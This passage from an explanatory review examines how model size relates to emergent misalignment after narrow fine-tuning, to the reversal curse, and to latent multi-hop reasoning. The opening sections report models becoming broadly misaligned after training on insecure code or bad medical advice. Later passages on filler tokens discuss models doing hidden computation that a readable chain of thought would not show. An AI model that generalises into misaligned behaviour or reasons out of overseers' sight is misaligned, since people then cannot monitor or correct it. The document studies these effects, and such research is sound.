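| Qwen3-30B, base model | 30 billion | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −0.97 |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the difference was 0.67. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90. This is the strongest evidence in this section that larger models generalise more broadly.

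Factors other than size clearly also affect how far a model shifts. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, yet the finished assistant shifted twice as far as the base model. Llama shifted further than a Qwen model more than three times its size. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, because only two open models, both above it, shifted significantly in both runs on code. But the medical data shifted all 12 models, so any such threshold depends on what the training text contains.

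Smaller comparisons give conflicting results. Schreiber and Goldstein cite one study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters in which the larger models were less affected, though the result was not statistically significant. In another comparison they cite, among Qwen3 models trained on medical data, about 42% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 9% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

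A trend with size could also reflect how far training has progressed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models usually became more misaligned as their loss on the narrow training data fell. A large model that learns the data faster may therefore shift further in the same number of steps. Schreiber and Goldstein's results support this concern. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps but showed no significant shift until later in training. Schreiber and Goldstein calculated their correlation with size from models at the end of training. Comparing models at equal loss would be fairer and might give a weaker trend.

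The form of the data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote harmful advice as code with the same content, and the effect fell sharply. They also found that medical advice and insecure code shifted the same model in almost unrelated directions, so even if a single vector can describe each shift, the two vectors differ. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a model's apparently rapid recovery after training on good advice largely disappeared once they matched the good answers to the bad ones in length. These results don't rule out an effect of size when every model sees the same data, but they do mean that a trend measured on one dataset may not hold on another.

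*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for eight kinds of bad behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Comparisons between models of different sizes are therefore also uncertain, because two models could get the same score without having learned the same thing.

Fine-tuning may shift a model's answers on many topics without the model inferring anything. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both copies changed their political answers considerably and in much the same way. One justified its full support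 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". If a large model shifts further than a small one, it may have drawn a firmer conclusion from its training data, or the training may just have disrupted it more.

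## Does the reversal curse disappear in larger models?

Increasing a model's size does not remove the reversal curse. When researchers train a model on invented facts in one order and test it in the other without letting it reason in writing, it does no better than chance. This was equally true of the GPT-3 models with 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Commercial models from 2025 and 2026 answer most reverse questions about real facts, but their training data may contain those facts in both orders.

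### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023, based on an experiment with 90 invented celebrities. For 30 of them, every training sentence put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The remaining 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to teach the models that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 documents.

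After this training, the largest GPT-3 could name 96.7% of the people whose descriptions had come first and describe 50.0% of those whose names had come first. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the questions reversed the training order, the model scored 0.1% and 0.0% respectively, no better than guessing.

Given three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed facts in the prompt with 100% accuracy, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. In the chatbot experiments, larger models did better partly because they were better at the tasks themselves. Here even the smallest model could already do the task almost perfectly, so the failure to reverse facts learned in training must come from how models store or retrieve them. The failure persisted with other training settings, a Llama model and a dataset of 40,000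 documents.

The reversal curse also appeared at every model size tested when models learned from instructions. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on 1,100 instructions for answering particular questions. For 1,000 of them, the training text also included the question followed by its answer, to show the models how to follow such instructions. They tested the models on the other 100. All three models answered over 80% of the questions correctly when the instructions had put the question first, but less than 7% when the instructions had put the answer first, as in "Answer with *Charlotte's Web* when you see" a question about a favourite childhood book. Even those few correct answers were probably guesses, because a model that has learned a list of answers can pick a book title for a question about books.

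### A flat line and a slow improvement

Larger models could be improving slowly without it showing in these accuracy scores, so the log-probabilities matter more here. Berglund and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-3 at each of four sizes. The table shows the average log-probability of the correct name and of a random wrong one.

| Parameters | Correct name | Random wrong name | Difference |
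|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.84 | −10.32 | −0.52 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.56 | −9.98 | −0.57 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.39 | −9.62 | −0.77 |
| 175 billion | −13.61 | −13.41 | −0.20 |

(One of the largest models gave both names unusually low probabilities, which pulls down both averages in the last row.)

The correct name was slightly less probable than the wrong one in 11 of the 12 models, though none of the differences was statistically significant. If the correct name had become ten times more probable with each tenfold increase in model size, while the wrong name's probability stayed the same, the difference in log-probability would have grown by about 6.2 from the smallest model to the largest. The significance tests imply an uncertainty of at least 0.5 in each model's difference, so a small gain could have gone undetected, but an increase of 6.2 would have been noticeable.

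Performance on the reversal curse doesn't improve with model size, so there is no trend from which to estimate the size at which models will succeed. This doesn't prove that a far larger model would fail, and Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that some setup they didn't try might work. But their results give no reason to expect success from size alone. Grosse and colleagues found that their estimates of influence depended on word order in models of up to 52 billion parameters, which suggests that the same is true of pretraining.

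### Why learning one direction leaves the other alone

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the failure with a very simple model. In its simplest form, the model is a table of numbers $\Theta$, in which $\Theta_{ij}$ is the score for token $j$ coming straight after token $i$. The model turns scores into probabilities like this:

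$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\Theta_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\Theta_{ik}}}$$

Suppose a training example has "Tom" (token $i$) followed by "John" (token $j$), meaning that Tom is John's parent. Training reduces the loss $-\log p(j \mid i)$, which depends only on the scores in Tom's row of $\Theta$. Each training step raises $\Theta_{ij}$ and lowers the other scores in that row. The reverse question requires predicting "Tom" from "John", which depends on John's row, and training on this example does not change that row.

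Real models represent tokens as vectors that overlap slightly, so training on one row does affect the others a little. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this helps:

$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $L(t)$ is the training loss at time $t$, $L_{\text{rev}}(t)$ is the loss on the reverse question, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, the training loss could fall to a millionth of its starting value and the reverse loss would still be at least 87% of its own starting value. The limit holds even when the model has seen every other pair in both orders. It requires random vectors with enough dimensions. More dimensions allow a smaller $\varepsilon$, so in this simple model wider vectors strengthen the guarantee that the reverse loss stays high.

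In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the usual network design, by analysing which solution training settles on. Many parameter settings would fit the training facts, but under their assumptions training tends towards one with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it measures the matrix's overall size and complexity.

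A two-by-two example gives the idea. Suppose the model learns only that Alice's husband is Bob. The columns stand for the person in the question and the rows for the person in the answer, with Alice first and Bob second:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 stores the fact about Alice's husband, and $x$ would store the reverse. The nuclear norm is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$, so the reverse entry stays at zero. In the full theorem, the right answer to a reverse question gets exactly the same score as every other name in its group. This matches the GPT-3 results, in which the correct name had no advantage over a random one.

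Ma and colleagues then add statements that seem to say nothing, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These put a 1 in each of the remaining corners:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For $x$ between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is now $\sqrt{5 - 2x + x^2}$, which is smallest when $x = 1$, so the same preference for simple solutions that left the reverse entry empty before now fills it in.

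One test used a Llama 3.2 model with only 1 billion parameters and 100 invented couples. Trained on the forward facts alone, the model answered no reverse questions correctly. With added statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", it answered nearly half correctly, although no training sentence put her husband Bob's name before hers. A plainer statement about her name did not work. Accuracy also fell from close to 100% for single-token names to only 10% for three-token names. Even so, changing the training text let a small model answer reverse questions that the largest GPT-3 model could not.

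### Two representations of one person

The effect of name length fits another explanation. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that models fail to connect different representations of the same thing. A model represents "Mary Stone" in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to produce it. If these two representations aren't connected, what the model learns about one won't help with the other.

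To test this, Wang and Sun gave each person a single vector instead of a name. The models saw many facts in both orders and had to reverse others that they had seen in only one. Ordinary transformers learned to do this well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second). Going from 1 layer to 18 made no consistent difference, while training on more people generally helped. But when Wang and Sun gave each person a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0% at every depth they tried.

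This result limits how far Zhu and colleagues' theorem applies. The theorem assumes fixed vectors for the tokens, but in Wang and Sun's experiment the vectors could change during training, which may be why the models succeeded. So a transformer trained to predict the next item can learn to reverse facts if it is given a consistent representation of each person.

Wang and Sun describe a further obstacle. People with similar names activate many of the same neurons, so learning something about one Smith also shifts the model's representation of another. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the representations of two people, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the neuron activations that produce them. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a$ by

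$$\Delta a = -\eta\|\alpha\|^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^\top\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The first term is the update that $a$ needs. The rest is interference from $b$, which grows with the overlap $\alpha^\top\beta$. Wang and Sun built a modified network that predicts representations of people instead of tokens, and it learned to reverse many facts. Adding layers made it worse at reversal, which fits their expectation that interference builds up from layer to layer. Making it about two-thirds wider helped only slightly. Their design also requires knowing in advance where each person's name begins and ends, so it can't readily replace current language models.

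### Other ways of training

The curse depends heavily on training a model to predict the next token. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two GLM models, which can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks. Both scored 0% in reverse when trained to predict the next token, but when trained to fill in blanks, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 88% and the 10-billion-parameter model 74%. Masked diffusion models learn by restoring randomly hidden words from the text on either side. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that one-layer versions scored 34% to 56% in reverse, while a one-layer next-token model scored 0%.

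These methods sometimes hide the name and have the model recover it from the description, which is close to practising the reverse question. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether this was essential by never hiding the name, and reverse accuracy fell to 0%. The paper also found that a fact and its reverse had quite different representations inside the successful models, as if each model had stored the fact twice.

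### Real facts and newer models

Real facts are a less controlled test, because nobody outside the companies knows in which orders the pretraining data stated them. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them. When they gave it each of those 1,573 parents and asked for a child, it named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for only 33%. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid discussing private individuals, but Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

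Later models still do worse in one direction. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a test in which models had to supply the next or previous line of a poem. GPT-4o supplied 82.7% of next lines correctly and 34.3% of previous lines. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better on previous lines, at 38.0%.

The gap is smaller for facts from Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 such facts. A direct question asks for what the article mentions later, such as where Oasis played their first gig. A reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse.

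GPT-5's gap of 9 points is far smaller than GPT-4's in 2023, but the two tests used such different facts that we can't tell how much of the change is due to the model. Celebrities' parents are mostly obscure, and people usually mention them in articles about their children. A newer model might pass a reverse test for three different reasons.

A model may answer a reversed question correctly because its training data contained the fact in both orders. An article may mention Oasis before the Boardwalk, but other pages about the club probably mention the club first. *RECALL* (2025) studies how patterns that occur naturally in pretraining text can weaken the curse. Asking who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, the best-known example, is now a poor test for the same reason. The question appears in Berglund and colleagues' paper, so a model trained on the paper, or on discussions of it, may have read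 the answer. A newer model trained on more text could therefore answer more reversed questions about real facts without getting better at reversing them.

**The model searched through candidates in a chain of thought.** When asked who Pfeiffer's son is, a model can list famous actors, recall each one's mother and stop when it finds a match. This is in-context reasoning, because each step uses a fact in the direction the model learned it. When GPT-5 could think before answering, its score rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Searching is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that written reasoning also helps models recall simple facts that need no intermediate steps.

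Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when both were multiple-choice. They concluded that models hold the association in both directions but struggle to retrieve it in reverse. They may be right, but the result is weaker evidence of a stored reverse link than it seems, because multiple-choice questions supply the candidate answers. With "Oasis" among the options, a model without that link could still recall where the band first played and check that against the question.

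The reversal curse also appears in a more recent model. Testing for it requires facts that the model has seen in only one order, and the model must answer without a chain of thought. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran such a test on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a model from 2025. Its training text gave many other facts in both orders, but after ordinary next-token training it still scored close to 0% in reverse. BERT, an older model with only 340 million parameters that learns by filling in hidden words, scored 86.4% on the invented celebrities from 2023. Gemma 3 4B is small by current standards, so the same test would be worth running on a model like GPT-5. That model should fail too if Zhu and colleagues' analysis carries over to full-sized networks.

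## What did early tests show about chaining two known facts?

Tests from 2022 to 2024 suggested that as models grow, their recall of single facts improves faster than their ability to combine them. But by 2025, cleaner tests had shown that the best models could chain some kinds of facts most of the time and other kinds almost never, so there may be no single trend for combining facts.

All these tests used natural facts, so the researchers could not be sure what the models had read about them.

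### A gap that did not close

Early tests by Press and colleagues, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023), measured the compositionality gap in GPT-3 models of different sizes. Accuracy on single-fact questions rose faster with size than accuracy on two-hop questions, so the gap did not shrink, according to *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024). Larger models seemed to answer more two-hop questions only because they knew more facts.

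Suppose a model gets 60% of two-hop questions wrong even when it knows both facts. If this gap stays constant, teaching the model every remaining fact can raise its accuracy on two-hop questions to 40% at most.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) argue in *The Two-Hop Curse*, the first version of their paper on two-hop reasoning, that severe limits on unwritten reasoning would make AI agents easier to oversee, because the agents could only plan in a chain of thought that people can read.

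But the compositionality gap depends only on final answers, so it doesn't show whether a model failed to find the bridge entity or found it and failed to use it.

### Testing each step inside the network

Yang and colleagues tested for each of the two steps separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 unfinished sentences of 52 kinds, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To finish this sentence by chaining, a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother was called Lula.

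Each layer of a network produces a vector, a list of numbers, for every token it reads. The network turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. Yang and colleagues applied the same conversion to the vectors from earlier layers, at the point where the model had just read "the singer of 'Superstition'". If $x$ is the vector at some layer, their recall score is

$$R(x) = \log \big[\text{softmax}(\text{LayerNorm}(x)\,W_U)\big]_{b}$$

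Here LayerNorm rescales the vector, $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token a score, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and $b$ picks out the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. The researchers then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", a song by a different singer. If the model had identified Stevie Wonder, $R$ should be higher for the original sentence than for the changed one. A model that ignored the song would pass this test about half the time.

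For the second hop, they asked whether the model makes use of the name. They compared its predictions for the full sentence with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", using a score $C$ that is higher when the two sets of predictions are more alike. Then they calculated what would happen to $C$ if they nudged $x$ in the direction that raises $R$ fastest:

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, C\big(x + \alpha \nabla R(x)\big)\right|_{\alpha=0} = \nabla C(x)\cdot\nabla R(x)$$

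A positive result means that slightly strengthening the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder brings its answer closer to the one it gives when the sentence names him. In a network with random parameters, the result was positive half the time. The test works even when a model is wrong about the mother's name, because it compares the model's predictions with each other rather than with the correct answer.

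The table shows each test's success rate at the layer where that rate was highest. In the second row, the researchers kept the song and replaced "the singer of" with a phrase such as "a plagiarist of".

| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

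The first hop improved with size, almost entirely between 13 and 70 billion parameters. The second hop did not improve. The number of sentence kinds on which the first hop succeeded more than 80% of the time rose from 18 to 34 in the test with a different song. The equivalent number for the second hop fell from 10 to 5.

In the smallest model, both hops succeeded together on up to 46% of sentences, compared with 25% if each were a coin toss. If the hops were unrelated, their separate success rates of 71% and 64% would produce a combined rate of about 45%, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones.

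The evidence that the second hop stayed flat also has a weakness. The test counts only whether the nudge helps, not how much, so a larger model could make much more use of the bridge entity without its score rising. Yang and colleagues also examined only one layer at a time and one possible route to the answer, so they regard their figures as a possible lower bound on what the models can do.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used a different method and also found that models often complete the first hop and still fail. They copied the vector from the end of the description into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe what the vector represents. When a model got a question wrong although it could answer both single-fact questions, the bridge entity appeared in the output in 46% of cases for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 57% for the 70-billion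 version. On questions the larger model got right, the figure was only slightly higher, at 63%.

### Why only the first hop might improve

Yang and colleagues do not establish why larger size helped with one hop but not the other. They suggest the cause may be a limit in the design of current models or in how developers pretrain them.

One plausible explanation is that pretraining rewards the first hop directly. People often write phrases like "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder", so a model can predict the next words better if it has recalled the name by the end of the description. Yang and colleagues found some support for this when they checked their recall score. In most of the middle and late layers of the smallest model, raising the score usually made the model more likely to produce the name after a comma.

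For the second hop, the model must use a name it has only prepared to output as if it had read that name in the text. Wang and Sun's account of the reversal curse, in which a model represents a person differently when reading a name and when producing it, suggests that this should be difficult. Biran and colleagues instead think the second lookup sometimes starts in too late a layer to reach the fact it needs, which would make depth the problem.

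### How a model can skip the middle step

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year, so the answer is the United States. But the model could get this right without using her birth year. Johansson is an American actress, so the model has probably read her name near "United States" many times and could answer from that association alone. It could also guess the United States because that country comes up so often.

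Shortcuts like these can make scores rise with model size even when reasoning does not improve. In the following invented example, neither model can chain facts, but the larger one has memorized more associations. In 80 of the 200 questions, the first and last items appeared together in the training text.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose single facts the model knows | 200 | 200 |
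| Right answers from a remembered association | 20 | 60 |
| Right answers from chaining | 0 | 0 |
| Compositionality gap | 90% | 70% |

If the experimenter removes the 80 contaminated questions, both models get 0 out of 120. The large model appears to be three times as good at combining facts only when those questions are included.

This makes the flat gap in GPT-3 harder to dismiss, because if larger models know more shortcuts, their gap should have shrunk even without better reasoning. However, the obscure facts that only larger models know may widen the gap.

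Biran and colleagues tried to catch shortcuts by deleting part of the question. If a model completes "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it doesn't need the full question, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 correctly answered more than 11,000 of the 82,020 questions with a part missing, so they removed those questions from its test. This filter helps but can miss some shortcuts. If a model has read a sentence that states whom the performer of "Imagine" married, it might need the full wording to recall the answer but still not be chaining two facts.

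Balesni and colleagues gave questions from this dataset to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They used the same kind of filter, counting only questions for which a model knew both facts. Every model did much better with a chain of thought. Without one, models scored 0% in more than half of the question categories, and even the Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 0% in about half.

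The researchers suspect that the successes came from facts that appeared together in pretraining. That would explain why scores varied so much between categories, but the experiment did not test it. Some of the zeros may also reflect small samples, because each model's 1,500 questions were spread over all the categories and the researchers then excluded those whose facts the model did not know.

### Countries and years

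Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, dealt with the problem more thoroughly. They excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training, as well as cases in which a model could guess the answer or get it from part of the question.

Latent composability is 100% minus the compositionality gap, measured with no chain of thought allowed. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year.

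The 80% is strong evidence against the view that models succeed only when they have seen the two ends of the chain together. The researchers also found the bridge entity inside the models more often for question types with higher composability, as one would expect if the models were going through the middle step. However, a large gap remained between answering directly and answering with a chain of thought.

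The 5% figure is a reason to doubt older tests. The bridge in the Scarlett Johansson question is a year, so a model that answers it correctly in an unfiltered test has quite possibly used a shortcut.

LLaMA-2 had also done well with countries in the 2024 experiments. When the task was to name the president of a country identified by its anthem, the second hop succeeded 84%, 89% and 82% of the time at the three model sizes, far above the average. That result alone was hard to interpret, because an encyclopedia article about a country is likely to mention both its anthem and its president. The 2025 result makes it more likely that models can chain two facts about a country even when the facts don't appear in the same article.

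It is unclear why years should be so much harder. One possibility is that countries are distinctive and much written about, while years such as 1984 and 1985 appear in very similar sentences. A slightly imprecise internal representation of 1984 could then easily lead the model to the wrong Olympics, whereas one of France would still be recognisable as France.

### Too small, or the wrong questions?

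The contrast between countries and years makes it unlikely that the models were simply too small to chain facts, because a network that can find a country and then use it has the basic mechanism for a second hop. The facts themselves, or how pretraining presents them, must also matter. The contrast doesn't rule out an effect of size, since a larger model might manage with less favourable facts or fewer examples.

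Comparing models of different sizes did not settle the question either. The LLaMA-2 experiments covered a tenfold range of sizes within one family, so they provided little evidence about the effect of different training text. Some of their questions could also be answered through shortcuts, and their measure of the second hop could miss an improvement. The 405-billion-parameter Llama scored zero on many kinds of question, which shows that a much larger model can still fail. It does not show whether the model needed to be larger still or whether combining those facts had never helped it predict its training text.

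In 2024, Yang and colleagues thought that progress might require different pretraining data, training objectives or network designs. They also suggested studying the kinds of question that existing models already answered well.

Later models had less trouble with numbers. Many of the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* have a number as their bridge, such as the age at which someone died, and accuracy on the full set rose sharply between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. That improvement could have come from size or training. To separate the two, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same text, repeat this with text that combines facts more often, and test all the models on questions that can't be answered by shortcuts.

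## How much better are the newest models at chaining facts?

The newest models chain facts far better than those of 2023. On one set of two-hop questions, GPT-4 answered about one in ten correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, answered more than half correctly. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered some questions that take four or five steps. It is less clear how much of this progress comes from better chaining rather than better recall, because scores depend heavily on which facts a question uses.

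### Questions built from numbers

The comparison between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro comes from Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. Balesni and colleagues had pointed out that models could pass earlier tests on real facts by using shortcuts, so Greenblatt linked his facts through whole numbers. Each question begins with a numerical fact, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death, or how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. That number is then used to look up an unrelated fact. It may be another element's atomic number, a state's place in the order of joining the union, or a year in the 1900s when someone won an Oscar or a Nobel Prize.

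One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. People have little reason to write about Tesla and radon together, so a shortcut is unlikely.

Chains can be made longer by adding facts, such as a state's motto, flower or number of counties, or the year or day of the month when a prizewinner was born. A three-hop question asks for the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37 and Nebraska was the 37th state, so the answer is Nebraska's flower, the goldenrod. A four-hop question starts from Che Guevara's age at death, which was 39. Elizabeth Taylor won best actress at the 39th Academy Awards and was born on the 27th of the month, so the answer is Florida, the 27th state.

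Greenblatt applied his 5% limit on guessing to both the intermediate numbers and the final answers. Otherwise a model could assume that everyone dies at 80, name element 80 and be right fairly often without knowing anything about the person. Claude Haiku 3.5, which can presumably guess fairly well, did very badly on the two-hop questions.

He also avoided descriptions that work almost as names. The phrase "17th US president" appears with Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may link it to him immediately. A question about the 17th president's birthday would then take only one real lookup.

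To check that the questions were fair, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 about each fact separately, and it got 99.7% right. It also got 96.8% of the chained questions right when it could reason in writing. If missing facts were its only problem, it would get about 0.997 × 0.997, or 99.4%, of the two-hop questions right without reasoning in writing. It scored below 31%, so its compositionality gap was more than two-thirds. Greenblatt describes this check only for Opus 4.5, but GPT-4 may not have known some of the facts, which would partly explain its low score.

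### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

The models had to answer immediately, and a response was marked wrong if it put any words before the answer other than a few stock phrases such as "the answer is". Greenblatt tried each question in three formats (plain, with filler tokens, and repeated five times) and reported each model's result for whichever format worked best.

| Model | Released | Two hops | Three hops |
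|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. On three-hop questions, GPT-4 scored no better than guessing might produce, and Opus 4 scored only slightly better than that. Of these three models, only Gemini 3 Pro can clearly chain three facts.

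A rough calculation shows why the four-hop result is interesting. Suppose a model knows every single fact and has the same probability $q$ of success each time it has to connect one more. Its accuracy on questions with $n$ hops would then be

$$A_n = q^{\,n-1}$$

With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two hops, which gives $q = 0.6$ and predicts 36% on three hops, close to the actual 34%. Without filler tokens, it scored 46% on two hops, which predicts 21% on three, and it got 18%. But the same formula predicts 22% on four hops with filler tokens, and the model did little better than guessing. The four-hop questions may contain harder facts. If they don't, something other than accumulated ordinary errors stops the model at the fourth fact, and the limited number of layers is an obvious candidate.

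Newer models also aren't always better at chaining facts, even when their developers present them as upgrades. Opus 4.5 came out six months after Opus 4 but did worse on these questions. One commenter on the post noted that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much to use and suggested that it may be a smaller model. That would fit the idea that size helps, but Anthropic doesn't publish the size of either model, and a company can cut prices for other reasons.

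### The effect of filler tokens

Counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Opus 4's accuracy from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions and from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% and from 18% to 34%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. For the models on which Greenblatt could vary the amount of filler or repetition, accuracy on two-hop questions rose smoothly as the amount increased.

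The ability to benefit from filler tokens is fairly new. Greenblatt noted in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) that earlier research had found no benefit from filler in models released before 2024. In that post, filler raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, a much smaller effect than Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro showed on chained facts.

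Gemini 3 Pro scores 60% with filler text and 46% without it, and it is debatable which should be the headline figure. One reader had taken the 60% to mean that the model answered straight after the question. Greenblatt replied that the model still writes no reasoning, and that the higher figure is more relevant to safety because a model at work usually has plenty of other text around in which to do hidden computation. That is a good reason to use 60% when asking what a model could work out unseen. The 46% figure is fairer for comparison with older tests, which used no filler, and is still almost five times GPT-4's best score.

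The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. On a related task, adding two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when each question appeared once with no worked examples. Repeating the question five times raised the score to 84.7%. Greenblatt does not know why repetition can substitute for examples. An older model that did badly when tested with only one kind of prompt may therefore have been capable of a higher score.

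### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

The addition task helps show what makes chaining hard. A typical question asks for the sum of an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. The model has to recall two facts, but it can look up both at once because neither depends on the other. In a harder version, which Greenblatt based on a prediction market question, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum.

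| Task | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add them and name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

These models easily name an element from its atomic number when asked directly, but fail when they first have to work out the number internally. The harder version leaves out atomic numbers as starting points, so the two versions draw on slightly different facts. This can't explain the drop, because sums that included an atomic number were about as easy as the rest. The table also shows a real difference between the two models that doesn't appear in the simple sums.

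Performance declines more gradually as sums get longer. Models were better at adding the answers to several questions than at answering a chain of the same length, though Greenblatt had expected a bigger difference. With six numbers to add, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, even though the typical total was 288. Its answers tended to be too low, especially with three or four numbers, perhaps because it sometimes left one out.

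A small factual error makes a sum slightly wrong, but it can lead a chain of facts to an entirely different answer. If a model thinks that Tesla died at 85 instead of 86, a sum that includes his age will be off by one, but the element with that atomic number will be astatine instead of radon. A commenter wondered whether larger models might store facts more precisely, which would improve chaining in particular. Greenblatt's results don't test this.

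Part of the difficulty is recalling facts from training, since Opus 4.5 has little trouble with chaining alone. Greenblatt put tables in the prompt that listed every possible answer at each step, such as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each year. Without a chain of thought, but with the question and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Evidently a single forward pass can perform several steps when the facts are in the prompt, although the same model could chain fewer than a third of the two-hop questions from memory. Greenblatt points out that the task with tables is easier because the model can match identical strings of text and needs no knowledge.

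### A lead that depends on the facts

Using different facts in the questions can almost erase the difference between two models. Greenblatt made an easier set of two-hop questions using facts about elements and states, which he expected models to recall more readily. He left out the prizewinners and some obscure starting points.

| Questions | Opus 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-hop set | 31% | 60% |
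| Better-known facts | 52% | 53% |

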